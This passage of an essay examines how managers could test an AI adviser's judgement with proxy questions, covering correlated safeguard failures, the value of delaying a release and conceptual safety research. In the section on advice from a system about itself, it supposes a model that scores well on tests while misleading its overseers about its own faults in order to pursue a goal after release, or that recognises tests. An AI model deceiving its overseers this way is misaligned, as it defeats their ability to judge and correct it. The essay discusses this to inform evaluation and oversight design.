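| How much risk is acceptable, and for whom? | None | The whole judgement |

The question about safeguards has one of the better proxies. Suppose one safeguard blocks harmful requests, another detects suspicious accounts, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both miss

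0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%.

Out of 10,000 attacks, 550 would succeed instead of 100. The builder of a case file could include evidence of a shared weakness, such as a record that both safeguards learned from the same examples, and calculate the answer. An adviser that repeatedly answered 1% would have a fault that matters for the real decision. An adviser that answered correctly would have shown that it can reason about dependence, but it might still misjudge how closely related the company's actual safeguards are.

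A similar calculation shows what testing is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous fault, and three more months would find 60% of such faults in time to fix them. The delay then reduces the chance of releasing a faulty model from 10% to 4%. If this is its only benefit, it is worthwhile when

0.06 × harm from a fault > cost of the delay,

which means that the harm must be more than about 17 times the cost. If the adviser has overestimated the testing and it would find only 30% of faults, the harm must be more than 33 times the cost.

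Proxy questions can help check an adviser's reasoning about the 6 percentage points, but not about how much worse the harm would be than the delay. Two managers might accept every probability and still disagree about the release, because one thinks the harm would be ten times as bad as the delay and the other thinks fifty. Part of their disagreement could be factual, since nobody has seen a harm of this kind. The rest might be about how to weigh a small chance of many deaths against a certain delay for patients whom the model could help. A high score on proxy questions gives the adviser no special authority to settle that second part.

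The managers might also be asking the wrong question, because they could release the model only to selected customers or without its most dangerous abilities. An adviser that carefully compared only the two original options would miss these alternatives, and a proxy that offered the same two options couldn't reveal the mistake.

### Advice from a system about itself

The adviser could be the new model itself, or another model from the same company. It might then answer every proxy question honestly, since it would gain nothing by lying about strategy games or jelly beans, but still have a reason to mislead the managers about its own faults. For example, training might have given it a goal that it can pursue only after its release.

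Proxy scores can't rule this out. Suppose that before testing, the managers think there is a 10% chance that the model would mislead them about itself. If honest and misleading models are equally likely to score well on the proxies, then by the same rule as in the case with two witnesses, the odds that it would mislead them stay at 1 to 9 even after a thousand correct answers. A high score is evidence that the model is competent, and a competent model that did mislead them would be harder to catch.

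The managers can make their questions more like the situation they are worried about. They could describe a fictional model with known faults and ask whether its developer should release it. They could also ask about a real model from the adviser's own family in which testers have found a fault they haven't announced. If the adviser judges other companies' models accurately but consistently misses faults in models from its own family, something is wrong, although the cause might be a shared blind spot and not deception. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because the adviser may recognise the tests or realise that they don't affect its own release.

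The managers would be better protected if they didn't rely on the adviser's word. They could use the adviser to suggest possible faults and experiments, then have other people or unrelated systems check its suggestions. They should also look for important evidence the adviser has left out, since a report can be misleading even when every statement in it is true.

### The case for indirect tests, and the doubts

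Supporters of using AI for strategic work argue that people can build trust in it through many indirect tests. A system could show that it forecasts well in many fields, rarely contradicts itself across large numbers of simulated questions, and rarely invents facts. Other AI systems could search for its weaknesses. The system could also predict how its conclusions will look to much better systems in 10 or 40 years. Supporters point out that AI has become useful for large software projects, where tests can't fully verify that a design is good either.

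They also argue that people should be just as suspicious of human strategists. Famous executives and commentators seldom take tests of judgement, and many would probably refuse. If the alternative to an AI adviser is a person with an unknown record, even imperfect proxies could provide better evidence of the AI system's judgement than there is of the person's.

Sceptics accept that a future system might give excellent strategic advice but doubt that anyone could tell. Without a direct test, decision-makers might never trust it enough to use it. Or they might trust it too much, because a system can have every skill on the list and still combine them badly. In a small example from Li and colleagues' game, the adviser with the best forecasts gave the worst advice.

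The comparison with human strategists is fair, but it leaves out the risk of shared mistakes. A hundred organisations that all consult the same model may make the same mistake together, whereas some of the mistakes would probably differ if they consulted different people. Using the model could therefore improve average judgement modestly while increasing the risk of a widespread failure. A test of one answer at a time wouldn't measure that risk.

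Predictions about what future systems will conclude would take decades to check, but an evaluator could run a shorter test now. They could ask a model which of its current conclusions its successor will reject, then compare the prediction with the successor's answers a few months later. This would test whether the model can identify which of its opinions are fragile. It wouldn't show that the successor was right, particularly if both models had learned the same errors.

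The problem is especially difficult for *conceptual* safety research, which uses arguments to study AI systems that nobody has built or can safely test. For example, researchers might want to know whether a model that is honest when little is at stake would stay honest if it could gain a great deal of power by lying. They can experiment on present models, but have to argue about whether the results would apply to a far more capable one. Training an AI to produce research that satisfies expert reviewers would not solve this, because experts can agree with a persuasive argument that is unsound.

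Some parts of this work have proxies. An evaluator can insert a false step into a sound argument and ask the system to find it. She can also present an old theoretical dispute as it stood before an experiment settled it, if the system hasn't learned the result. When a new argument implies something about present models, she can ask the system for its prediction before anyone runs the experiment. These tests can expose a careless or overconfident researcher. They are less useful for judging whether an argument has left out the most important consideration, because an evaluator can plant only the flaws she already knows about.
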